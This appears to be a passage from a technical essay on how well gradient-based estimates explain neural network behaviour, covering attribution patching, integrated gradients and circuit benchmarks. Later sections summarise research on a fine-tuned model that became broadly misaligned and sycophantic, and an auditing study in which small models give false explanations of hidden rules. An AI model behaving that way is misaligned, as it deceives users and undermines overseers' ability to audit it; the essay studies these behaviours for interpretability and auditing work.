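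Larger interventions help distinguish A from C only if they reach values where the two behave differently. Moving the coin from 5 to 500 is a bigger change than moving it from 5 to −5, but A and C respond to it identically. If the coin were to the right in every test, A and C would get the same results, however many tests we ran.

### Whether a local explanation can be enough

A defender of local explanation can reply that this requirement is too strong. Someone who wants to know why a model gave an output on a particular prompt hasn't asked what it does on other prompts. Woodward himself requires a generalization to hold only under some interventions, and he counts the relation between a car's gas pedal and its speed as explanatory even though it can fail in many ways.

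A nonzero derivative passes a version of Hitchcock and Woodward's neighborhood test. However small a relative error someone will accept, there is a neighborhood in which the first-order estimate is at least that accurate. The doctored law of falling bodies has no such neighborhood. Hitchcock and Woodward also accept approximate relationships as explanatory, and they concede that depth and accuracy can conflict. A precise formula for one prompt may therefore be more useful than a rough one for all prompts. A derivative is a good tool for an engineer who wants to know whether slight sensor noise could alter a network's output.

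This defense works when the question is about small differences. The local facts explain why A's output is 0.9999 and not very slightly lower, because they include how the output would change if the coin were slightly nearer. They don't explain why A moves right instead of left. They are the same for A and C, but "because the coin is on the right" is correct for A and not for C. Questions about motives are usually about large differences like this, such as why a model wrote a threat instead of an ordinary reply.

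Calling an explanation "local" can also mean either that it concerns only one prompt or that it concerns only small changes. The defender is right that a question about one output can justify looking at only one prompt, but it doesn't justify looking at only small changes. Moving the coin to −5 in a single run, with everything else unchanged, is enough to show that the coin's side affects A's behavior but not C's.

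### Limiting the error with curvature

Mathematics offers several ways to get from derivatives to a range, but each needs information from beyond the original point. The most direct is to limit how fast the derivative itself can change. For a function f with a continuous second derivative, Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(x+h) = f(x) + f'(x)\,h + \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\xi)\,h^2$$

where ξ is some point between x and x + h. The first two terms are the first-order estimate, so the last is its error. Nobody knows ξ in advance, but if the second derivative never exceeds M in size between x and x + h, the error is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}Mh^2$.

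The second derivative of tanh never exceeds about 0.77 in magnitude, so the error of a first-order estimate is at most about 0.385 times the square of the change in input. If the coin in front of agent A moves from 5 to 4, the error is therefore at most 0.385. Between 4 and 5 the second derivative stays below 0.0027 in magnitude, which lowers the limit to about 0.0013. The actual error is 0.0004, since the first-order estimate is 0.99973 and the true output is 0.99933. For a move from 5 to −5, the limit based on 0.77 is 38.5, which is useless because the output always stays between −1 and 1.

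The same calculation can guarantee that A will not turn round. With the limit of 0.77, A's output must stay positive as long as the coin moves by less than 1.61. If we use only the fact that the slope of tanh never exceeds 1, we can guarantee this only for moves of less than 1.00. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proves a general result of this kind: if a model's curvature is small enough, a guarantee that uses the gradient covers a larger range than one based on a slope limit alone. The paper also tightens both kinds of limit by anchoring them, which means comparing only pairs that include the given input, not all possible pairs. At c = 5, anchoring raises the slope-based guarantee to 3.38 and the curvature-based one to 3.15, so here using the gradient no longer extends the guarantee. The coin actually has to move by 5 before A stops.

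The limit M applies to a whole region, so a derivative at one point cannot supply it. For example, C's slope jumps from −1 to 1 as the coin passes the agent, so no finite M covers a range that includes that point. To assume that the curvature limit for A also applies to C would be to ignore the difference between them.

Researchers can calculate such limits for real networks from their weights. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) calculates limits on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, over a convex region. The method requires continuous second derivatives, which excludes networks built from max(0, ·). When the region is small enough, its limits are tighter than those that ignore the gradient. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) also uses the second derivatives at the original point and limits how quickly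 they can vary, which leaves an error that grows with the cube of the change. This helps most when the change is small. So these methods can certify a stable relationship around an input, but they are weakest for the large interventions that separate A from C.

### Adding up derivatives along a path

Integrated gradients, which the previous section described briefly, covers a larger distance by using many derivatives. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method. A researcher chooses a baseline x′, such as an all-black image, and takes the straight line from it to the actual input x. The score of input i is

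$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The integral averages the derivative along the line, and the factor in front multiplies that average by the distance the input moves. The inputs' scores add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

With the agent and the wall fixed, the coin's score under this method depends on the baseline. Starting from c = −5, the score is 2.00 for A and 0 for both B and C. The score for C is 0 because its negative slopes on the left cancel its positive slopes on the right. Starting from c = 0, where the coin and the agent are in the same place, the score is 1.00 for A and C and 0 for B. The first baseline separates only A from the other two and the second separates only B, so it takes both baselines to tell all three apart.

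When only one input moves, completeness makes its score equal to the difference between the outputs at the two ends, which the researcher could have found by running the agent twice. The integral adds information only when several inputs move and the method has to divide the total among them, and then the result depends on the route. For $x_1x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (5, 1000), the straight line gives each input a score of 2500. Moving $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives 0 to $x_1$ and 5000 to $x_2$, and the opposite order reverses the scores, though the total is always 5000. Neither straight-line score is the effect of setting that input alone to 0, which would lower the output by the full 5000.

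In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that the straight line treats the inputs as independent. They study genes, which often regulate one another. If a model's prediction uses only the regulated gene, the standard method gives the regulator no credit. Their version bends the path to follow known causal links among the inputs, so the regulator receives indirect credit. In simulations, it ranked the inputs about as accurately as an older, much slower method. But it needs a causal graph of the inputs, and its scores describe causal links in the cell as well as the model.

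A path method also needs gradients to integrate along the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that path methods are well defined when the gradient exists and is continuous, and that networks using max functions may not meet this condition. A single kink on the path doesn't affect the integral, which is why the calculation for C works. But the function max($x_1$, $x_2$) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the integral along that line is undefined.

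Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they ask researchers to report their baseline and path along with their scores. They cite a comparison of six methods in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. Some of that disagreement may reflect different questions, as with the two baselines for the coin, so it doesn't necessarily mean that any of the methods has failed.

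### Averaging squared derivatives over a range

Engineers who work with slow computer simulations face a similar problem. They want to know which inputs matter across the whole range of likely values, so that they can ignore the rest. A standard measure is the total Sobol index of an input, the share of the output's variance that involves that input, either alone or in combination with others. Estimating it takes many runs of the simulation. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, study a cheaper test, which averages the squared derivative over the range:

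$$S_i^T \le \frac{C(\mu_i)}{D}\int\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 d\mu$$

Here $S_i^T$ is the total Sobol index, D is the variance of the output, and μ is the probability distribution of the inputs. The Poincaré constant, $C(\mu_i)$, depends only on the distribution of input i and limits how much a function with small slopes can vary over that distribution. If the right-hand side is below, say, 5 percent, the engineer can ignore the input. For the sum of two independent standard normal inputs, the derivatives are 1, the constant is 1 and the variance is 2, so the bound is ½ for each input, which is exactly its share of the variance.

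Now let the coin vary uniformly between −5 and 5 while everything else stays fixed. For A, the squared derivative averages 0.133, about four million times its value at c = 5. The constant for this range is 10.1, so the variance of the output can be at most 1.35. The actual variance is 0.80. For B, the average is zero, which is correct because the coin never affects its output. C has the same average as A, because squaring removes the sign of the slope. Its upper limit is therefore also 1.35, but its actual variance is only 0.058. The average squared derivative can't distinguish A from C, even though it includes derivatives from both sides of the agent.

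A large average doesn't show that an input is important either, since the formula gives only an upper limit. For example, the function 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of zero, but its squared derivative averages about 50.

The inequality assumes that the inputs vary independently and that the function has no jumps. Networks built from max(0, ·) have kinks but no jumps, so they meet the second condition. Independence is harder to satisfy inside a language model, because activations in the same layer usually vary together. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) proves a version that can weight derivatives more heavily in some parts of the range than in others, provided that a matching inequality holds for the distribution.

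A gap in the range is a more serious problem. Roustant and colleagues describe an input spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. A smooth function can be 0 throughout the first interval and 1 throughout the second. Its derivative is then zero at every value that occurs, yet its output varies, so no finite constant can make the inequality true. Something close to this happens to A if the coin is always between 4 and 6 units away, on either side. The squared derivative averages about 0.0000002, while the output switches between almost 1 and almost −1. Similarly, if an evaluation used only two clearly different kinds of prompt, the derivatives could be tiny on both kinds even though the model's behavior changed greatly between them.

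### A formula that is exact for one input

Accuracy at a single point can look like a much stronger result than it is. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, rewrites a language model's calculation on one prompt as a set of matrices, one for each token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one part in a million at 32-bit precision. Golden shows this for several open model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

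Many operations in these models multiply a linear term by a nonlinear one. In attention, for instance, the nonlinear term is the attention weights, which depend on the tokens. Golden computes the nonlinear terms for the prompt, treats them as constants, and differentiates what remains. The result is the "detached Jacobian".

One such operation is Swish, which multiplies x by the sigmoid σ(x). At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.8808 and the output is 1.7616. Freezing the sigmoid at this value turns the function into 0.8808x, which gives exactly 1.7616 at x = 2. The ordinary derivative there is 1.0908, because it also includes the change in the sigmoid. Multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, a poor reconstruction of the output. But if x rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.1093. The ordinary derivative predicts a rise of 0.1091, while the frozen version predicts 0.0881. At x = −2, the frozen version gives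 −1.76, but the true value is −0.24.

The detached Jacobian of a whole model has the same limitation. Golden states that it reproduces the output only at the input for which it was computed "and not in the local neighborhood", and that every new prompt needs its own matrices. Like the doctored law of falling bodies, it gives the right value at the chosen point and wrong ones nearby, so it doesn't describe how the output depends on the prompt. An error of one part in a million shows that the reconstruction is accurate for that prompt, but not that the same matrices would predict the effect of changing a word.

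In some networks, a Jacobian that reproduces the outputs exactly at one input also does so across a range of inputs. The small network in the first section has max(0, ·) as its only nonlinearity and adds no constants. Multiplying its Jacobian at (2, 1) by that input gives the exact outputs, 8 and 5. The same matrix also gives the exact outputs at (4, 3), which are 20 and 9, and at every other input where $x_1$ is greater than the absolute value of $x_2$, so that region is its range of invariance. The matrix stays exact there because the network has no factors in that region that change with the input, whereas a language model has them in nearly every layer.

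Golden's matrices do describe one invariant relationship. If someone changed the embeddings but held every frozen nonlinear factor at its old value, the matrices would predict the output exactly, however large the change. This is a direct effect in the sense of the previous section. In Golden's prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", replacing "Marin" with another place name would change the attention weights as well as the embedding, so the matrices for the original prompt would not predict the model's output for the new one.

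## How well first-order estimates predict real interventions

Researchers can check how often first-order estimates fail in practice by making the full change to a neural network and comparing the result with the estimate. The agreement they have found ranges from very strong to none, depending on the model, the task and the exact intervention being predicted.

### Attribution patching

Patching one component of a network, such as a neuron or a layer, takes one extra run, so a researcher who doesn't know which component to patch may need many runs. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Patching each in turn would take 2.7 billion runs for that prompt alone.

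Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. Neel Nanda worked on it while at Anthropic and gives much of the credit to colleagues there. As Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains, the method uses gradients to approximate the results of patching between two similar prompts that differ in a key detail. With the prompts about the capitals of Germany and France, a researcher would:

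1. run the model on the German prompt and store every activation;
2. run it on the French prompt and store every activation;
3. choose a measure of the output, such as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Berlin", and compute its derivative with respect to every activation in the German run;
4. multiply each component's derivative by the difference between its two stored activations.

The third step takes a single backward pass, the procedure that training also uses. It starts from the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer, so it reaches every activation on the way. The whole method therefore costs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components the network has. If a component's activation is a in the German run and a′ in the French run, the estimate and the true effect of patching are

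$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a m(a), \qquad \Delta = m(a') - m(a)$$

where m is the measure as a function of this component's activation, with the rest of the German run free to respond.

Suppose a component's activation is (1, 2) in the German run and (3, 1) in the French run, and the gradient is (0.5, −1). The estimate is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. In the earlier example of a recovery score, the measure was −2 on the German prompt and 4 on the French one, so attribution patching would predict that patching this component raises the measure from −2 to 0, recovering a third of the difference.

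Kramár and colleagues rank components by these predicted effects and then patch them, starting with the largest. This exposes components whose estimates are too large, but an important component with an estimate near zero may never be patched. To look for such cases, they patch random groups of the unchecked components, which gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect is likely to be.

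### Why important components can get small estimates

One reason first-order estimates miss real effects is that attention weights can saturate. The model gives each earlier position in the text a match score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one score changes, its weight follows a sigmoid. If a position has a weight of 0.001, raising its score by 6.9 lifts the weight to about 0.5, but the first-order estimate is a rise of only 0.007. Kramár and colleagues correct this in AtP\* by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. In a test on Pythia-12B, this removed many of the misses.

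First-order estimates can also go wrong when a component's effects cancel. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 10 and an indirect effect of −9, so the total is 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which is 90 percent too low. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. If the network has 11 layers and the indirect effect runs through one of them, the component's score rises from 0.1 to 1.1, which is enough for a researcher to notice it. Among the worst misses that this step repaired, two components had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which fits this explanation. A third had no direct effect, so its cancellation must have been of another kind, perhaps between two indirect routes.

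The largest errors may come from nonlinearity spread across all the later layers. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimates with real patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 percent of the range of true effects. The curvature of the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the local curvature to correct the estimates produced errors of more than 750 percent.

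Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, computed through the rest of the network. This requires one more backward pass for each component a researcher wants to correct. For large changes, they divide the path from a to a′ into five steps and recompute the derivatives at each. The table shows the remaining error, in percent, on a names task, where the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and a facts task, where it has to recall a fact.

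| Model and task | First-order estimate | With curvature | With curvature, in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

For Pythia, a single correction doubled the error because the patch was too large for the curvature at the starting point to describe. The correction barely helped on factual recall. So even if attribution patching worked on one task, a researcher can't assume it will work on a new task with the same model.

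Underestimating a component's effect can also cause researchers to miss it. Zhang and Wang ranked attention heads in GPT-2 by real patching and by attribution patching. One head ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who patched only the top 20 heads from the attribution ranking would have missed it. The curvature correction moved it up to 12th.

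Zhang and Wang's reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. A high score warns that the estimate may be inaccurate. On Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the components with errors above 50 percent. But it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. The score is more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for certifying that an estimate is correct.

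The estimates can be too large or too small. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the method to the connections between components and found that the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice the true size. For one connection the researchers examined, the response flattened as the change grew, so the initial slope overestimated the total effect. When attention is saturated, the response starts flat, so the estimate is too small.

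For some models, the estimates are almost useless. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested models that turn images and written instructions into robot actions. For one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.089, statistically indistinguishable from zero. For one type of change to the input, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the true effect was negative.

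### Correcting the estimates

Several methods replace the gradient at the starting point with a more representative one. The simplest uses the gradient halfway between the start and end points. If the measure is x² and x goes from 1 to 3, the true change is 8. The slope at the start gives an estimate of 4, and the slope at the midpoint gives exactly 8. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that midpoint gradients also came closer to the true effects in language models, although the match is exact only when the measure is quadratic.

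A more common approach borrows from integrated gradients. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it, the researcher blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, computes the gradient for each blend, and multiplies the average gradient by the component's change in activation. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), this is meant to catch components whose gradient is small only because the measure is flat around the original prompt. The benefit varies by task. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the connections that plain attribution patching selected on a grammar task did not reproduce the model's behavior at all until there were 1,000 of them. On a task about categories of things, 2,000 connections selected by the integrated version reproduced the behavior fully, while the same number selected by the plain version reproduced only half of it. On the names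 task, both versions did clearly worse than real patching.

Blending the prompts changes every component at once, whereas patching changes only one. The gradients are therefore averaged over runs in which the rest of the network has also changed, and the result may not approach the true effect of a single patch however many blends the researcher uses. Zhang and Wang avoid this in their comparisons by integrating separately for each attention head, but they estimate that for a model with 8 billion parameters this would take about 25 days per task on one graphics processor.

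Relevance patching, or RelP, instead changes the backward pass, replacing the ordinary derivatives with coefficients from an older technique for dividing credit among a network's parts. *RelP* (2025) compared both methods with real patching in eight language models and found that relevance patching was more accurate, especially for the outputs of whole layers. But its coefficients aren't derivatives, so a nonzero score doesn't guarantee that some small intervention would have an effect, and the reason to trust the method is its record of agreement with real interventions.

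Researchers can also use a few real patches to correct the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a single prompt many components' estimates are wrong in the same direction. They patch a small representative sample, find the median error and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use the remaining computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma 2 9B, with 256 real patches per layer, this left 17 to 26 percent less error than using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

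The sample used to estimate a correction has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the components with the largest estimates and used it to correct the others, the results got worse in eight of nine settings. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. Corrections learned on earlier prompts cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent on factual recall but increased it by 52 percent for one model on the names task.

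### Matching the estimate to the intervention

Estimates and experiments sometimes disagree because they measure different things. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows this in flyvis, a network small enough to test completely. Flyvis models the part of a fruit fly's brain that detects motion. Its wiring follows a map of real fly neurons, and it has 604 connections between cell types. Dhawan intervened on every connection, one at a time, in ten trained versions of the network and for two kinds of moving pattern.

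An experimenter can remove a connection by setting its signal to zero or by replacing the signal with its average over other movies. Using the average removes what the connection conveys about this movie but keeps its usual level of activity. The two interventions can rank connections in opposite orders. Suppose connection P carries a signal of 10 and averages 9, connection Q carries 4 and averages 1, and the output rises by 2 for each unit of either signal. Setting the signals to zero lowers the output by 20 for P and 8 for Q, while replacing them with their averages lowers it by 2 for P and 6 for Q.

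A first-order estimate has to use the same replacement as the experiment. In Dhawan's comparison, an estimate designed for average replacement had a rank correlation of 0.872 with the true effects of that replacement, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship. An estimate designed for zeroing had a correlation of 0.126 with the same true effects. The derivatives were equally accurate in both cases, but the second estimate multiplied them by the wrong change.

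The mismatched estimate was still fairly good at finding the most important connections. Given one connection from the true top 20 and one from outside it, the matched estimate ranks them correctly 97 percent of the time and the mismatched one 93 percent. But even the matched estimate placed only about 13 of the true top 20 in its own top 20. A researcher could use either estimate to choose connections to test, but would need the matched one to estimate how much each connection matters.

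Integrated gradients did worse than the simple estimate here. Its matched correlations for the two patterns were 0.565 and 0.385, compared with 0.884 and 0.860 for the simple estimate. Dhawan's version scaled all 604 connections together along its path, while each experiment replaced only one, which probably explains some of the gap.

On Woodward's account, an intervention sets a variable to a particular value, so the causal claim "this connection matters" is incomplete until it specifies what signal would replace the connection's own. The replacement must also remove what the experimenter means to remove. Dhawan found that a connection's average signal during the same movie still carried information about that movie, so replacing the signal with that average was a poor test.

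### From single effects to circuits

Researchers often want to find a circuit, a set of components and connections that together produce some behavior. Accurate effect estimates for single components aren't enough to find one. If an output is the larger of two activations and both are 5, setting either one to zero changes nothing, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. Even real patching would give both activations a score of zero if it were done one activation at a time.

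Dhawan encountered this problem in the fly network. If the highest-ranked connections make up the circuit, keeping them and setting all others to zero should reproduce the network's behavior. Even when Dhawan ranked connections by their true individual effects, it took a median of 320 of the 604 connections to reproduce the direction and strength of the response on at least six of eight test movies. With the ranking from first-order estimates, it took all 604. Using these estimates made the result worse, but most of the difficulty would remain with perfect estimates.

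The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits in language models. It keeps a proposed circuit intact, replaces everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt, and calculates a recovery score like the one for patching, based on a difference between two logits. The score is 0 if the result matches the network with every component replaced, and 1 if it matches the whole network. The test is repeated for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them. One of the benchmark's two summary scores is the area between 1 and the curve of recovery against circuit size, so 0 is perfect. Random circuits score about 0.7.

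On the names task in GPT-2, real patching of each connection scored 0.02 (lower is better), and attribution patching scored 0.03 with a tiny fraction of the compute. On the same task in Qwen 2.5, real patching scored 0.49, attribution patching 0.16, and the integrated version of attribution patching 0.03. Overall, the integrated version that blends the two prompts did best.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons why estimates could beat the real patching they approximate. They ran real patching on fewer examples because it was so slow, and it measures each connection alone, while the benchmark replaces many at once. Blending the prompts also changes many activations together, which may be why that method does well on this benchmark despite doing poorly on single connections in the fly network. A good MIB score is therefore evidence that a method finds useful sets of connections, but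 not that its estimate for any one connection is accurate.

MIB also confirms that the choice of replacement activations matters. On the names task in GPT-2, estimates that assumed replacement with average activations scored 0.28, almost ten times worse than those that assumed replacement with activations from the contrasting prompt, which the benchmark uses.

By September 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led the official leaderboard with a method that learns from joint interventions. The method gives every component an adjustable score. At each training step, it chooses a random circuit size, partly replaces the low-scoring components, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. It still uses gradients, but it computes them while many components have already changed, and it repeats the process thousands of times. It scored 5.6 on the benchmark's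 other summary measure, the area under the curve, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

Arora and colleagues point out that a circuit can have a larger logit difference than the whole network, and that the leaderboard score rises with this difference without limit, so these scores are not percentages. A very high score shows that the chosen components strongly favor the right answer, but not that they behave like the full model. On a measure that gives higher scores to small circuits that preserve the answer, the method's advantage over integrated gradients was smaller, and in some tests it scored slightly lower.

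### What could cause an output and what did

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used first-order estimates to study misbehavior in a language model. OpenAI had trained the model to give inaccurate health information, which made it misbehave on other subjects too. For some prompts, the model gave an acceptable answer on one attempt and a misaligned one on another. The researchers collected 35 such pairs and looked for the internal differences behind the differing answers.

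They described the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of directions such that each activation is a combination of only a few. The researchers call each direction a latent, and their list typically has about two million. For each latent they estimated how much less probable a given answer would be if the latent's activity z were replaced with its average over many prompts, $\bar z$:

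$$\text{score} = \frac{\partial \log p(\text{answer})}{\partial z}\,(z - \bar{z})$$

They averaged the score over the tokens of each prompt. Then they subtracted the score for the acceptable answer from the score for the misaligned one, which cancels much of what the two answers have in common. They averaged these differences over all 35 pairs, ranked the latents by the result, and kept the top 100.

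Dupre la Tour and Mossing distinguish between what could cause an answer and what did. The gradient alone identifies the first, and multiplying it by the latent's difference from its average, as the formula does, identifies the second. Suppose that raising latent A by one unit would raise the answer's log-probability by 5, but A is at its average level on this prompt. Latent B has a slope of only 1 but is 3 units above its average. A's score is 0 and B's is 3. Someone who wanted to push the model towards this answer should choose A, because its slope is steeper, but only B made this answer more likely than it would have been at average activity.

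A claim that something "did cause" an effect still depends on the comparison with average activity, as it does for the connections in the fly network, and on the first-order estimate. The researchers warn that this estimate is poor when the gradient is taken at a flat part of the response.

They therefore tested the 100 latents by steering. They suppressed each latent in the misaligned model and added it to a separate model that behaved well, and GPT-5 graded the answers. Many of the latents changed the rate of misbehavior. The effects were more common and larger on average than for 100 latents chosen because their activity differed most between the two models. A second case study, of a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs, reached the same conclusion using 148 pairs of answers.

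The same latent ranked first in both studies and also had the strongest steering effect. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percent in one study and unwarranted endorsement by 40 percent in the other. The researchers call it the "provocative" feature because it promotes words such as "outrage" and "screaming" and responds most to heated political writing.

Steering is a real intervention, so it doesn't have the errors of the first-order estimate. But adding a latent to a well-behaved model shows only what the latent could cause. Suppressing it in the misaligned model is closer to a test of what it did cause, although the grades are for new answers, not the 35 the researchers began with. A more direct test would set the latent to its average on each original prompt and recalculate the probability of the original answer. The score estimates this quantity, and measuring it for only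 100 latents would take little compute.

### Predicting a model's decisions

Ranking a model's components well doesn't guarantee that someone can predict what the model will do. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues tested this with 720 small language models, each trained to follow a hidden rule. Every input had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them. In one scenario, a model might answer "yes" to a question about a policy violation when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models also learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and some weren't trained to give explanations.

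A language model acting as an auditor saw ten inputs and the audited model's decisions on them. In some cases, it also received the output of one interpretability tool or the audited model's own explanation. The auditor then wrote a rule, and a second language model applied it to 90 new inputs. The table shows the percentage of decisions on the new inputs that the second model predicted correctly.

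| Information beyond the ten examples | No explanation training | False explanations | True explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 74.9 | 72.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 73.1 | 81.8 |
| None, but a search over possible decision trees | 77.1 | 78.5 | 76.3 |

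When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. When its explanations were absent or false, gradients and relevance patching added about 3 to 5 points, and the other internal tools did not reliably help. With three examples instead of ten, the advantage of relevance patching grew to about 10 points.

The last row is a demanding comparison because the method used no language model and no internal information. It took a majority vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples. It beat plain gradients when the explanations were false and almost matched relevance patching. It had an advantage because the hidden rule was known to be a decision tree, which nobody would know about an ordinary model. Still, its success shows that the right analysis of the ten examples could have provided much of what the gradients supplied.

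Zhong and colleagues also examined what determines each tool's scores. In one scenario, whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for an additional 56 percent of the variation in relevance scores, 19 percent in gradient scores, and about 2 percent or less in the other tools' scores. The scores of the logit lens, which reads intermediate activations as predictions of words, depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used that field. Only the gradient methods distinguished well between fields the model based its decision on and fields it only represented.

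Relevance patching and plain gradients had less of an advantage in predicting decisions with the most complicated rules, which had four fields. Relevance patching reached 60.8 percent and plain gradients 58.6, compared with 57.2 for the examples alone and 59.0 for copying the decision from the most similar example. The margins of error are above 2 points, so these differences are hard to distinguish from chance.

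Yet relevance patching helped the auditor identify the right fields much more for these rules than for rules with only one field. It raised the auditor's score for finding the relevant fields and leaving out the irrelevant ones from 34 to 57 out of 100. Knowing the fields wasn't enough because a rule with four fields has 15 decision points, and each can have its own threshold. A gradient may show that a decision depends on the estimated risk, but not that the answer changes at 70. To find the threshold, the auditor needs to see decisions on both sides of it.

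## Whether the perturbation changes the variable it is said to change

When gradients helped the auditor in *Pando*, they picked out fields that already had names, such as the estimated risk. Activations inside a model have no such labels. A researcher may find that moving the activations in some direction reliably raises the score of a word that would begin a threat. This shows that the direction affects the score, but to conclude that the threat of shutdown affects it, the researcher also has to show that the direction is the model's variable for that threat.

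Suppose one activation, t, tracks whether a text threatens the model with shutdown, and another, u, tracks how urgent the text sounds. The score of the threatening word is y = 3u. A researcher compares emails that announce a shutdown with ordinary emails. The announcements also sound more urgent, so the average difference in (t, u) between the two sets is (1, 1), and the researcher labels this direction "threat of shutdown". Adding this difference to the activations raises y by 3, as the derivative predicts, and the relationship holds for changes of any size. But y depends only on u, so the label is wrong: the direction affects y by changing urgency, not the threat of shutdown.

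### Surgical and fat-handed interventions

Philosophers call an intervention surgical if it affects the outcome only by changing its target. They call it fat-handed if it also changes something else that affects the outcome by another route. In the example, the move along (1, 1) is surgical if its target is the vector but fat-handed if its target is t. Researchers can overwrite numbers exactly, but this guarantees only that the change to the vector is surgical.

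An intervention on a concept has to change the neurons that carry the concept, and those neurons affect the output, but this alone doesn't make the intervention fat-handed. Dong notes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that Woodward revised the definition to deal with such cases. If a variable consists of lower-level parts, an effect that runs through those parts doesn't count as bypassing the variable. So if a concept consists of a pattern across a hundred neurons, changing that pattern is a way of changing the concept, and it is fat-handed only if it also changes something else that matters to the output. To know whether it does, the researcher needs to know which pattern makes up the concept, and that is often what the experiment was meant to discover.

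A variable can also be too coarse to have a definite effect. Dong imagines a trial in which patients with a medium level of total cholesterol are 20 percent less likely to develop heart disease than patients with a high level. The two main components of total cholesterol are LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. If a patient's risk score is 2 × LDL − HDL, raising total cholesterol by 10 through LDL alone adds 20 to the score, but raising it by 10 through HDL alone subtracts 10. The derivative of risk with respect to total cholesterol therefore has no single value, and a larger or better-controlled trial wouldn't supply one.

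Dong doubts that there is a general recipe for avoiding such variables, partly because a variable can be too coarse for one outcome and adequate for another. For example, a direction that combines danger to the model with danger to its users might have a definite effect on how serious a reply sounds but not on whether the model acts to protect itself, because the two kinds of danger could push that decision in opposite directions.

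### The dispute over attention weights

*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) applied Woodward's account to experiments on attention weights, which researchers had often presented as a guide to which words a text classifier relied on. Jain and Wallace had found that they could sometimes scramble the weights without changing the classifier's performance, and that they could find very different weights that gave the same output. Serrano and Smith had found that they could sometimes set more than 90 percent of the weights to zero without affecting performance.

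Grimsley and colleagues agree that attention weights don't explain a classifier's output, but they deny that these experiments were surgical. They argue that a surgical intervention must hold the other relevant variables fixed, and that the weights belong to a larger system that includes the layers before them. They also argue that if one variable affects another only through intermediate variables, no surgical intervention can reveal the effect, because holding the intermediate variables fixed would block it. They conclude that attention weights can't provide causal explanations.

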